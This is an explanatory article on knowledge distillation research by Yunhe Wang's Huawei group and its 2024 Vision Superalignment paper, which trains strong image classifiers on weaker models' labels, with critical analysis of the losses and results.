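# Yunhe Wang's knowledge distillation research and the vision superalignment paper

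## Strong teachers, weak teachers and Yunhe Wang's group

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to match the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to turn a large network into a small one that takes less computing power to run. Yunhe Wang, a Chinese computer scientist, worked on it for years with colleagues at Noah's Ark Lab, the AI research centre of the technology company Huawei. In February 2024 he and five co-authors reversed the arrangement in *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), training strong image models on the predictions of weaker ones. They took the idea from OpenAI, whose researchers had tried it on language models two months earlier. OpenAI was interested in superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend when the systems are more capable than the people who supervise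 them.

### Hard labels, soft labels and distillation

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a list. Suppose the classes are car, truck and carrot, and the picture shows a BMW. The ground truth, the correct label supplied with the dataset, is "car", or (1, 0, 0) as probabilities. A trained network might output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). These probabilities are its soft label, and the most probable class, "car", is its hard label.

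The 0.09 and the 0.01 both belong to wrong answers, but the network gives a truck nine times the probability of a carrot, and that ratio carries information about what BMWs look like. A boxier car might get (0.60, 0.39, 0.01). Both cars have the same hard label, but a student that trains on soft labels also learns that the second car looks rather like a truck. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) made this argument with a BMW, a garbage truck and a carrot in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and later researchers call their method vanilla KD. In a forerunner of this method, Rich Caruana and his collaborators had compressed a large group of networks into a single one.

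There is a practical snag. A good teacher is often so confident that its wrong-class probabilities sit very close to zero, where they have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, $T$. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

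Normally $T$ is 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. At $T = 2$, the BMW's soft label changes from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to about (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). The student trains at the teacher's raised temperature and uses $T = 1$ afterwards.

The vanilla KD loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a weighted sum of two terms. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$L_{\text{KD}} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(q, y) + \lambda\,T^2\,\text{CE}(q^{(T)}, p^{(T)})$$

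Here $q$ is the student's prediction, $p$ the teacher's, and $y$ the ground truth; the superscript marks predictions softened at temperature $T$. CE is cross-entropy, $-\sum_i \text{target}_i \log(\text{prediction}_i)$, which is lowest when the prediction equals the target. The first term therefore pulls the student towards the correct label, and the second pulls it towards the teacher's prediction. Softening shrinks the second term's gradients by a factor of roughly $T^2$, so that term is multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the ground-truth term. They kept that term because a small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and it helps if the student errs in the direction of the correct answer.

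Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison slightly favours distillation, because the network that made 146 errors was trained without regularisation, the usual measures against overfitting. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network gave that digit for images of other digits. It still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly after the researchers adjusted its bias against answering "3". They tuned that adjustment on the test set, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

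Vanilla KD is a logits-based method, meaning it uses only the teacher's final predictions. Hint-based methods also match intermediate features, the values that the teacher's middle layers compute. Guo and colleagues trace this branch to FitNet, a 2014 method by Romero and colleagues. The teacher's and student's predictions can always be compared if both networks share a list of classes. Hints give the student more to learn from, but they are harder to use because the networks' middle layers may differ in size and in what they represent.

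### OpenAI's weak supervisors

Distillation usually assumes that the teacher is the better model. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI dropped that assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the main way of aligning chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. It is much less clear what happens when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and nobody can check whether it is safe to run.

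The team had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and trained a stronger model on its labels. For the language tasks, they first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the ground truth for half of a dataset. (A pretrained model has already learned from a large general body of data, and fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.) The small model then labelled the other half, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned the large pretrained model on ground truth instead to see how well it could do with correct labels, and called that result the strong ceiling.

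Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. It isn't obvious that this should happen, because the loss rewards the strong model for imitating the weak labels, and it might learn to reproduce their errors. The hope was that pretraining had already given the strong model most of what it needed for the task, so that even flawed labels would bring that ability out.

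To measure how good the outcome was, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

In a hypothetical case, a weak model gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model gets 80% when trained on ground truth and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. Weak supervision closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 75%. If the strong model had scored only 60% with the weak labels, the same as its supervisor, PGR would be zero. Because PGR is a ratio, it can be high even when the gain is small. If the weak model scored 78% and the strong model scored 80% with ground truth and 79.5% with weak labels, PGR would again be 75%, for a gain of 1.5 points.

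The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels almost always produced a student better than its supervisor, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task. On 22 language datasets, which the team had converted to yes-or-no questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies people will prefer, it was usually around 10%. The reward modelling result is uncomfortable because, of these tasks, that is the one companies used to align their chatbots.

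The students were also picking up some of their supervisors' mistakes. To discourage this, the team added a term to the loss that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answers. Guo and colleagues later named the result AugConf, and the name is handy:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x))$$

In the first term, $f(x)$ is the strong model's prediction for an input $x$ and $f_w(x)$ is the weak model's soft label. This is the teacher-matching term of vanilla KD without the temperature. The second term replaces the teacher's label with $\hat{f}_t(x)$, the strong model's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1 depending on whether it exceeds a threshold $t$. Neither term uses the ground-truth labels, which have their own term in vanilla KD.

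To see what the extra term does, suppose that on one question the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the strong model gives it 0.1, and the threshold is above 0.1, so the strong model's answer rounds to 0. With $\alpha$ at zero, training pulls the strong model up towards 0.6, until it agrees with the weak model. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the two terms together are equivalent to a single target of 0.3, halfway between 0.6 and 0, and the strong model can keep answering "no". This helps only if the strong model's original answer was right. Burns and colleagues started $\alpha$ at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

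They set the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half counted as "yes". This suited their datasets, which had about equal numbers of yeses and noes, but they warned that the method is practical only when there are few classes. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. When Guo and colleagues restated the loss for images, they dropped the threshold and used the strong model's ordinary hard label. Their own loss, AdaptConf, sets the weight separately for each image.

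On the language tasks, the confidence term raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap between the models was widest, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

How well this carries over to people supervising superhuman systems depends a lot on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In one test, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak model's answer into the prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. In a separate, simpler experiment, they replaced the weak model's mistakes with random ones at the same error rate, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. So a student does well when its supervisor's errors are hard to predict.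 Future models that have read a lot of human writing may be very good at predicting human errors, and the team listed this as one way their setup could be too optimistic.

Another worry was leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data contained plenty of text in which people answer questions much like those in the test, so the test may have been easier for it than a task no human has done well would be for a superhuman model. An experiment in the appendix avoided this problem by using images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks that had never seen a classification label, because they were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images. The researchers froze both networks, trained only a final linear layer on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet pictures, and tested on another 10,000.

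| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet. The stronger one gained more accuracy but has the lower PGR, because it had a larger gap to recover. Burns and colleagues gave no ImageNet result for the confidence loss, so when Wang's group took up the subject, it was still unknown whether the loss would help with images. The introduction to *Vision Superalignment* credits the OpenAI work with results in language processing and reinforcement learning but omits the ImageNet experiment, the paper's closest precedent.

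### Wang and his co-authors

Wang received his doctorate from Peking University in 2018 and joined Huawei the same year, after an internship at Noah's Ark Lab. A profile in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, *华为90后“盘古少帅”王云鹤开启创业，新公司天使轮估值达1亿美元*, lists model compression, which makes networks smaller so that they need less computation, among his main research fields. He became director of the lab in March 2025, a year after the vision paper, and confirmed his resignation on 28 March 2026, according to Li's *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (2026). He now runs Jiyuan Lvdong, an AI agent company whose chief technology officer, Kai Han, co-authored the vision paper.

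The other authors are Jianyuan Guo, Hanting Chen, Chengcheng Wang, and Chang Xu of the University of Sydney. Guo and Chen contributed equally and are listed first, while Yunhe Wang is listed last and is the corresponding author. Four of his five co-authors had written about distillation with him before, according to his publication list on the computer science bibliography site dblp (*Yunhe Wang 0001*). Xu co-authored a paper on "portable student networks" in 2018, and Chen was first author of one on training students without the original data in 2019. Guo and Han worked on distilling object detectors in 2021, and Guo, Han and Xu were all on two distillation papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, only months before the vision paper. The fifth co-author, Chengcheng Wang, has earlier titles with Yunhe Wang on object detection and a dataset of species photographs, though the list would not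 include any distillation work he did with other people.

Yunhe Wang has not explained in any known interview or essay how the distillation research led to the 2024 paper. The evidence for a connection is indirect: who wrote the papers, which earlier work they cite, and how far their losses and experiments resemble each other.

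## The group's distillation research from 2018 to 2023

Yunhe Wang's early distillation papers addressed the problem that accurate image classifiers needed more memory and computing power than a phone could offer. Distillation could shrink them, but researchers had to choose how to measure the match between student and teacher. For middle-layer features in particular, many measures were possible and none was obviously the best.

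Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Portable Student Networks*, avoided the choice by training another network to make the comparison. They borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. In their version, the student replaces the generator. The discriminator learns to classify features as the teacher's or the student's, and the student learns to produce features that the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's.

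*Learning Student Networks via Feature Embedding* (2018) also works on features. Its "locality preserving" loss is meant to keep images that are close together in the teacher's feature space close together in the student's. In *Distilling portable Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Translation* (2020), the group compressed GANs themselves. They used a large image generator as the teacher for one with a half or a quarter as many channels, and also used the teacher to supervise the student's discriminator.

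### Distilling without the original data

Ordinary distillation requires the images that the teacher network was trained on, and a company that compresses other people's networks may not have them. The owner may want to keep photographs private, or the files may be too large to send. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, is about 95 megabytes, while the ImageNet dataset is more than 120 gigabytes and would take over three hours to upload at 10 megabytes per second.

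The group published three papers on this problem between 2019 and 2021. All three include a test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with ResNet-34 teaching ResNet-18, a network about half its size. The target is about 94.3% accuracy, which the student reaches through distillation with the original training images.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, manufactured the missing images. They trained a generator that turns random numbers into pictures, and used the frozen teacher to judge the results. Three terms in the generator's loss describe how a teacher usually responds to real training images:

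- It puts nearly all its probability on one class.
- Its features are strongly active.
- Over a large batch, its predictions are spread evenly across the classes.

The student then learns from the generated pictures and the teacher's predictions for them. It reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without seeing a real image, compared with 95.58% for the teacher and 14.89% for a student trained on pure noise. On the MNIST digits, accuracy fell from 98.20% to 42.07% without the third term, which spreads the generated pictures evenly across the classes.

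Chen and colleagues treated the teacher's top class for each generated picture as "pseudo ground-truth" and made no allowance for mistakes. They had some justification, since a generated picture has no independent correct label and the generator is trained to produce pictures that the teacher classifies with confidence.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Compression on the Cloud*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained the student on real photographs. They asked the owner for a small sample of the original data and looked for similar pictures in a large unlabeled collection. To find them, they trained a classifier on the sample (the "positive" examples) and the collection (a mixture of relevant and irrelevant pictures), then kept the pictures it classified as relevant. Starting from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier selected roughly 110,000 pictures from ImageNet, and the student reached 93.75%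 accuracy. When the researchers instead chose about 270,000 ImageNet pictures by hand, using category names, the student reached 93.44%.

The selected pictures were unbalanced, with about 30 times as many dogs as planes. To correct this, Xu and colleagues added up the teacher's predicted probabilities for each class and gave rarer classes more weight, so that one plane counted for about as much as 30 dogs. They acknowledged that the teacher's predictions were "contaminated with noise", which would make the weights slightly wrong, so they generated several slightly altered sets of weights and trained the student to do well under the worst of them. But they assumed that the teacher was well trained and the errors were small. The correction also applies only to the class weights, so the student still learned to match whatever the teacher predicted for each picture.

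In *Learning Student Networks in the Wild*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) went further and tried to correct the labels. (This Guo is Tianyu Guo, not Jianyuan Guo of the vision paper.) They selected unlabeled pictures without the owner's sample, keeping those on which the teacher was most confident, reasoning that these were more likely to resemble the original data and less likely to have wrong labels. The student then trained on the teacher's hard labels as well as the usual soft labels. For the hard labels they added a noise adaptation matrix, a table of the probability that the teacher will pick class $i$ when the true class is $j$.

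If the teacher labels 91% of trucks correctly, the matrix starts by spreading the remaining 9% evenly over the other nine classes, 1% each, and training adjusts these numbers. If the teacher's wrong label for a truck is usually "car", the car entry might rise to 9%. When the student gives a picture a 100% chance of being a truck, the matrix converts this into a 9% chance that the teacher will label it "car". If the teacher does label it "car", the student's cross-entropy penalty is about 2.4, instead of 4.6 with the initial 1%, so training pushes the student less strongly to copy the mistake.

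On CIFAR-100, the student scored 75.73% with soft labels alone. Adding the hard labels uncorrected lowered this slightly to 75.60%, while correcting them with the learned matrix raised it to 76.35%. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 94.02%, close to the target. ImageNet was much harder. The student scored 61.75% using a million Flickr photographs, compared with 68.67% for distillation on the original images.

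Of the group's papers before 2024, this one comes closest to the problem of a fallible supervisor, although the teacher's mistakes come from labelling unfamiliar pictures rather than from being the weaker model. The teacher, ResNet-34, is a better classifier than the student, ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues cite Noisy Student, another group's method in which the student is at least as large as the teacher, but they cite it for its handling of noise and unlabeled data, and their own students stayed small. According to dblp, Wang and other colleagues applied data-free distillation to language models in November 2023.

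### The small data pitfall

Meanwhile, other researchers had been publishing refinements of vanilla KD, usually with evidence from CIFAR-100 that they beat the original. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *VanillaKD*, suspected that results on this benchmark overstated the refinements' advantage. They focused on two of the best, both logits-based. DKD puts more emphasis on the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes, and DIST trains the student to reproduce correlations in the teacher's predictions instead of the exact values.

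They first reran the comparison with a stronger training recipe. On ImageNet, they trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, used a different optimiser and distorted the images more. On CIFAR-100, they trained for 2,400 passes instead of 240, also with extra distortion. The table shows by how many percentage points vanilla KD trailed the better of the two refinements.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | Earlier recipe | Stronger recipe |
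|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 1.41 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 4.66 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56, ResNet-20 | 1.31 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32×4, ResNet-8×4 | 2.99 | 2.25 |

The deficit nearly disappeared on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it stayed above two points for both pairs, growing for one and shrinking for the other. Hao and colleagues called this the "small data pitfall", meaning that a method can look better on a small dataset but lose its advantage on a large one.

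CIFAR-100 also has smaller pictures and fewer classes than ImageNet, and the experiments on it used different networks, so dataset size may not be the only reason the results differ. To isolate size, the researchers trained on 30%, 60% and all of ImageNet, keeping the total number of training steps the same. They report that the best refinement's lead over vanilla KD falls from 2.17 points on CIFAR-100 to 0.28, 0.14 and 0.01 on the three portions of ImageNet. The largest drop is the first, where the teacher and student change along with the dataset. The teacher changes again for the last figure, from BEiTv2-B to the larger BEiTv2-L, but another of their experiments used BEiTv2-B on the full dataset, and there vanilla KD is ahead by 0.02 points. With the same networks throughout, the refinements' lead therefore goes from 0.28 to 0.14 to roughly zero. That fits the theory, but the whole effect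 is about a third of a point. The paper makes a good case that these refinements add little on ImageNet with enough training, but it is less convincing that dataset size explains all of the difference from CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 73.46% accuracy with vanilla KD under the stronger recipe, slightly above the 73.31% listed for its teacher, ResNet-34. But the student also had the ground truth and a long training run, so the result is weak evidence of what a student can learn from a teacher's labels alone.

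Hao and colleagues then compared logits-based methods with four hint-based ones, using ResNet-50 as the student, which scored 79.80% without a teacher. The strongest teacher, BEiTv2-L, scored 88.39%.

| Method | Taught by ResNet-152 | Taught by BEiTv2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-based (range of four) | 79.33–80.06% | 79.11–79.50% |
| DKD | 80.49% | 80.77% |
| DIST | 80.61% | 80.70% |
| Vanilla KD | 80.55% | 80.89% |

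Every hint-based method performed worse than every logits-based one. With BEiTv2-L as teacher, the hint-based students did worse than a ResNet-50 trained without a teacher, probably because BEiTv2-L is a transformer, a very different kind of network from the convolutional ResNet-50. The researchers found that ResNet-50's features were much more similar to ResNet-152's than to BEiTv2-L's. Training a student to match features that its architecture does not naturally produce may be ineffective. Hint-based training was also slower in most cases, and the slowest method took about two-thirds more computing time than vanilla KD.

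Another experiment removed the ground truth from the vanilla KD loss, leaving only BEiTv2-L's soft labels. Accuracy barely changed, going from 80.89% to 80.87%, and from 81.68% to 81.65% with twice as much training. One version that included the ground truth, using ordinary cross-entropy for the correct labels, reached 80.49%, which was lower than without the ground truth. This result matters for training on a model's labels alone, but it depends on the quality of the teacher. BEiTv2-L had learned the ImageNet classes and was right 88% of the time, so its predictions already carried most of the information in the ground truth. The correct labels would add more if the teacher were wrong much more often.

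A better teacher did not always produce a better student. On the longest training schedule tested with both teachers, ResNet-50 reached 82.35% accuracy with the smaller BEiTv2-B and 82.27% with BEiTv2-L. Training the teacher on more data did help. Pretraining BEiTv2-B on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, raised the student's accuracy from 81.97% to 82.35%.

Training the student on the larger collection was less successful. The teacher gave the ImageNet-21K pictures soft labels over its usual 1,000 classes, and the student learned from these before moving on to ordinary ImageNet. For the same number of training steps, accuracy fell from 82.35% to 81.98%. Hao and colleagues suspected that too many of the pictures belonged to none of the teacher's classes. The group had met much the same problem two years earlier with uncurated photographs, but this time they did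 not correct for it.

Long training also contributed a lot to the success of vanilla KD. ResNet-50 reached 83.08% accuracy after 4,800 passes through ImageNet. Lucas Beyer and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that distillation needs long training, and Hao and colleagues describe that work as the closest to their own.

### Teachers and students of different kinds

In *One-for-All*, Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023) wanted to keep some guidance for the middle layers rather than use only final predictions, even though features can transfer badly between different kinds of network. They considered three families of image classifier. Convolutional networks analyse an image by building up from small neighbourhoods. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, often use patches too but process them with simpler layers.

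Copying a teacher's features could severely reduce a student's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the researchers paired a convolutional teacher, ConvNeXt-T, with a small transformer student that scored 72.63% when trained alone. With FitNet, the original hint-based method, the student scored only 24.06%. But FitNet worked well on ImageNet when the teacher was ResNet-50. It raised the score of one transformer student, DeiT-T, from 72.17% to 75.84%, compared with 75.10% for vanilla KD. The researchers guessed that ResNet-50's small filters capture local texture that a transformer loses when it divides the image into patches. The evidence against hints is therefore a little more mixed than the results in *VanillaKD* suggest.

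Their own method, OFA-KD, divides the student into four stages and adds a small branch at the end of each. Each branch converts the features at that point into a prediction over the classes and is trained to match the teacher's final prediction. This guides the middle layers directly without requiring them to reproduce the teacher's features. The researchers remove the branches after training, so the finished student is no slower. With DeiT-T as the teacher and ResNet-18 as the student, using all four branches together raised accuracy from 70.62% to 71.34%.

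They also changed the loss. Different kinds of network can disagree about the wrong classes even when both get the right one. A convolutional network may find a car and a truck similar because both have round wheels, while a transformer may separate them by their overall shape. Hao and colleagues wanted the student to pay relatively more attention to the correct class, where no such conflict arises. Write $y$ for the correct class, $p_c$ for the teacher's probability for class $c$ and $q_c$ for the student's. Leaving aside the weights and temperature, the vanilla KD loss contains $-\log q_y$ from the ground truth and $-p_y\log q_y$ from the teacher. Together these make $-(1+p_y)\log q_y$. The OFA loss raises the factor in brackets to a power $\gamma$, which is at least 1:

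$$L_{\text{OFA}} = -(1+p_y)^{\gamma}\log q_y - \sum_{c\neq y} p_c \log q_c$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, this is vanilla KD. Raising $\gamma$ to 1.4 increases the factor from 1.90 to about 2.46 if the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, but only from 1.10 to 1.14 if that probability is 0.1. The extra emphasis therefore varies from image to image and is largest when the teacher is confident and correct. Guo and colleagues later also used a weight that varies by image, in a loss that doesn't use ground-truth labels.

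The best value of $\gamma$ was 1.4 when DeiT-T taught ResNet-18, and 1.1 when ResNet-50 taught DeiT-T. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to the teachers, arguing that a larger $\gamma$ makes up for the less reliable predictions of DeiT-T, which has 72.17% accuracy against ResNet-50's 80.38%. That may be right, but the students also differed, and one experiment transferred knowledge from a transformer to a convolutional network while the other did the reverse. A fair test would train the same student with each teacher. The formula also gives reason to doubt the explanation, because $p_y$ is small on images that a weak teacher gets badly wrong, so a larger $\gamma$ has almost no effect on them. Any benefit must come mainly from images where the teacher already favours the right answer.

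Hao and colleagues tested OFA-KD on 15 pairs of networks on ImageNet and 12 on CIFAR-100, and it beat the other methods in all of them. Its largest margin was 8.0 points on CIFAR-100 but less than 0.8 on ImageNet. One would expect this difference from the small data pitfall, and the CIFAR-100 margin deserves the same suspicion that the group had recommended for other people's methods. A strong teacher from another family was not always the best choice. ResNet-18 reached 71.85% accuracy when it was trained using OFA-KD with Swin-T, a transformer with 81.38% accuracy, as its teacher. It reached 72.10% with ResNet-34 as its teacher, although ResNet-34 is only 73.31% accurate.

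Swin-T was difficult to use as a student because, when trained alone, it was already more accurate than several of the intended teachers, including Mixer-B/16, an MLP that scores 76.62% on ImageNet. The researchers therefore made two smaller versions, Swin-Nano and Swin-Pico, so that every teacher in the published ImageNet and CIFAR-100 comparisons was more accurate than its student had been when trained alone. This was reasonable in a study of compression, since a weaker network is not needed to teach a stronger one when correct labels are available. But it excluded the case of a weaker teacher and a stronger student, which four of the researchers studied a little over three months later in the vision paper. Swin-Nano still caught up with its teacher, scoring 75.53% on ImageNet when trained alone and 76.63% after learning from Mixer-B/16.

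## The 2024 paper: a weak image model supervises a stronger one

*Vision Superalignment* studies the case that the One-for-All experiments left out, where the student is the better network. Guo and colleagues point out that image classifiers were beating people on ImageNet in 2015, years before superhuman chatbots became a concern. They tested whether a weak "vision foundation model" could supervise a stronger one. The term could cover models that link images to text or generate images, but they chose image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet because engineers can adapt these to many tasks.

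Most of their students don't fit that definition well. The exception is ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. For the CIFAR-100 students, the paper describes an ordinary procedure for training a network from scratch and mentions no pretraining. This is an important difference from OpenAI's setup, which was meant to use weak labels to bring out abilities the strong model already had. A ResNet-56 with random starting weights has no such abilities. It is "strong" only in that it would learn more than a smaller network from the same correct labels.

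### Familiar pairs with the roles swapped

The experiments look a lot like the group's distillation work with the teacher and student swapped. In *VanillaKD*, ResNet-56 taught ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, while in the 2024 paper ResNet-20 teaches ResNet-56. ResNet-8×4 likewise teaches ResNet-32×4, and on ImageNet ResNet-18 teaches ResNet-34. The competing methods, apart from OpenAI's AugConf, also come from distillation. They include vanilla KD, DKD, the hint-based FitNet and ReviewKD, and RKD, which matches the relationships between images rather than their features.

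Guo and colleagues argue that a weaker classifier can still teach a stronger one because it has "dark knowledge", distillation researchers' name for the information in the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes. But ResNet-20's top choice is wrong for 31% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures, so the student needs a way to determine when to rely on its predictions.

The 2024 paper cites two precedents. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students the same size as their teachers and found that the students did significantly better. One of their variants used the teacher's confidence to weight the training examples. The second is Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) developed at Google and described in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*.

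In Noisy Student, Xie and colleagues used students that were as large as their teachers or larger, so Guo and colleagues understate the method when they describe it as distillation between models of equal size. In the main Noisy Student experiment, a network with 66 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) labelled a huge collection of photographs for a student with 480 million. With ordinary training, the teacher's architecture scored 85.0% on ImageNet and the student's scored 85.5%. After the first round, the large network served as the teacher for two more, and accuracy reached 88.4%.

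So a smaller and slightly weaker image model had already helped to train a stronger one more than four years before the vision paper. But the student also had other advantages. It trained on ImageNet's correct labels as well as the teacher's, and on 81 million extra photographs. The researchers also distorted the student's training pictures and randomly disabled parts of its network during training, while the teacher used its full network to label undistorted pictures.

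### How AdaptConf weights each image

AugConf mixes the weak model's soft label with the strong model's own hard label, and uses the same proportion for every image. Burns and colleagues note its similarity to self-training, an older technique in which a model learns from its own predictions. Guo and colleagues thought a fixed proportion was too crude, since sometimes the weak model is right and sometimes the strong one is. AdaptConf replaces the constant $\alpha$ with a weight $\beta(x)$ that depends on the image:

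$$L_{\text{AC}}(f) = (1-\beta(x))\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \beta(x)\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))$$

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x)))}{\exp(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))) + \exp(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}_w(x)))}$$

As before, $f(x)$ is the strong model's prediction and $f_w(x)$ the weak model's. The hats mark their hard labels.

The formula for $\beta$ looks complicated but simplifies a lot. Cross-entropy with a hard label is just minus the logarithm of the probability given to that class. Let $p_{\max}$ be the strong model's probability for its own top class, and $p_w$ its probability for the class that the weak model chose. Then the two exponentials are $1/p_{\max}$ and $1/p_w$, and at a temperature of 1

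$$\beta = \frac{1/p_{\max}}{1/p_{\max} + 1/p_w} = \frac{p_w}{p_w + p_{\max}}$$

If the two models predict the same class, $p_w$ equals $p_{\max}$ and $\beta$ is 0.5, however confident either model is. If they disagree, $p_w$ cannot be larger than $p_{\max}$, so $\beta$ cannot exceed 0.5. For example, $\beta$ is about 0.05 when $p_{\max} = 0.9$ and $p_w = 0.05$, and about 0.43 when $p_{\max} = 0.4$ and $p_w = 0.3$.

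Guo and colleagues explain that the strong model should rely on its own prediction when it has good reason to, and they treat a soft label close to the hard label as a sign of confidence. The printed formula does the opposite, giving the strong model's own label the least weight when the model disagrees with the teacher most confidently.

Suppose the strong model gives a picture a 90% chance of being a truck and a 5% chance of being a car, while the weak model gives it 10% and 80%. The two terms of the loss together are equivalent to a single target of about 15% truck and 76% car, so training pulls the strong model towards the weak model's prediction. AugConf with $\alpha$ at 0.5 would set a target of 55% truck and 40% car, and the strong model could keep predicting "truck".

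Putting minus signs inside the exponentials would turn the weight into $p_{\max}/(p_{\max}+p_w)$, which is 0.95 in the truck example and matches the explanation. The simplest guess is that the printed formula contains a sign error, and the experiments may have used a different version.

The paper's analysis of $\beta$ doesn't settle this. Guo and colleagues calculated $\beta$ for validation images at four points in training and found that it was 0.5 for more and more images. They took this to mean that the student was coming to agree with the teacher's correct classifications. But both versions of the formula give 0.5 whenever the models agree, including when both are wrong.

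They also say AdaptConf is easier to tune. Accuracy changed more when they varied AugConf's $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 than when they varied AdaptConf's temperature from 0.1 to 8. The comparison is uneven if the printed formula is right, because no temperature can raise $\beta$ above 0.5. A high temperature moves $\beta$ towards 0.5 for every image (in the truck example, a temperature of 8 moves it from 0.05 to 0.41), so AdaptConf behaves much like AugConf with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

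### Training with the correct labels as well

Most of the experiments give the student the ground truth in addition to the weak teacher's predictions. The comparison is then with the same student trained on the ground truth alone. Five of the pairs give a fair picture:

| Dataset | Teacher (accuracy) | Student | Ground truth alone | With vanilla KD | With AugConf | With AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
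| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 (68.93%) | ResNet-56 | 72.94% | 73.81% | 73.86% | 74.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 (66.85%) | ResNet-50 | 80.43% | 78.64% | 80.75% | 80.98% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 (69.75%) | ResNet-34 | 73.47% | 73.68% | 73.80% | 74.16% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (80.36%) | ViT-B | 83.53% | 83.62% | 83.70% | 83.86% |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-101 (67.42%) | ViT-B | 75.28% | 75.60% | 75.90% | 76.03% |

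(iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plant and animal species.)

AdaptConf has the best score in every row and in all the other CIFAR-100 and ImageNet pairs. But vanilla KD also improves the student in nine of the eleven CIFAR-100 pairs and all three ImageNet pairs, so most of the time a weak teacher helps without any special loss. The new losses matter most when the teacher is much weaker than the student. When MobileNetV2 teaches ResNet-50, which it trails by almost 14 points, every older distillation method makes the student worse, while both confidence losses make it slightly better.

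The abstract claims that the method "surpasses the outcomes of fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets". The only evidence for this comes from experiments like these, in which the student has a weak teacher as well as the whole dataset's correct labels. They show that a weak model can usefully supplement correct labels, but not that it can replace them, which is what superalignment is about. The abstract also claims an advantage over "strong-to-strong generalization", but no table includes a student taught by a copy of its own architecture, as in born-again networks.

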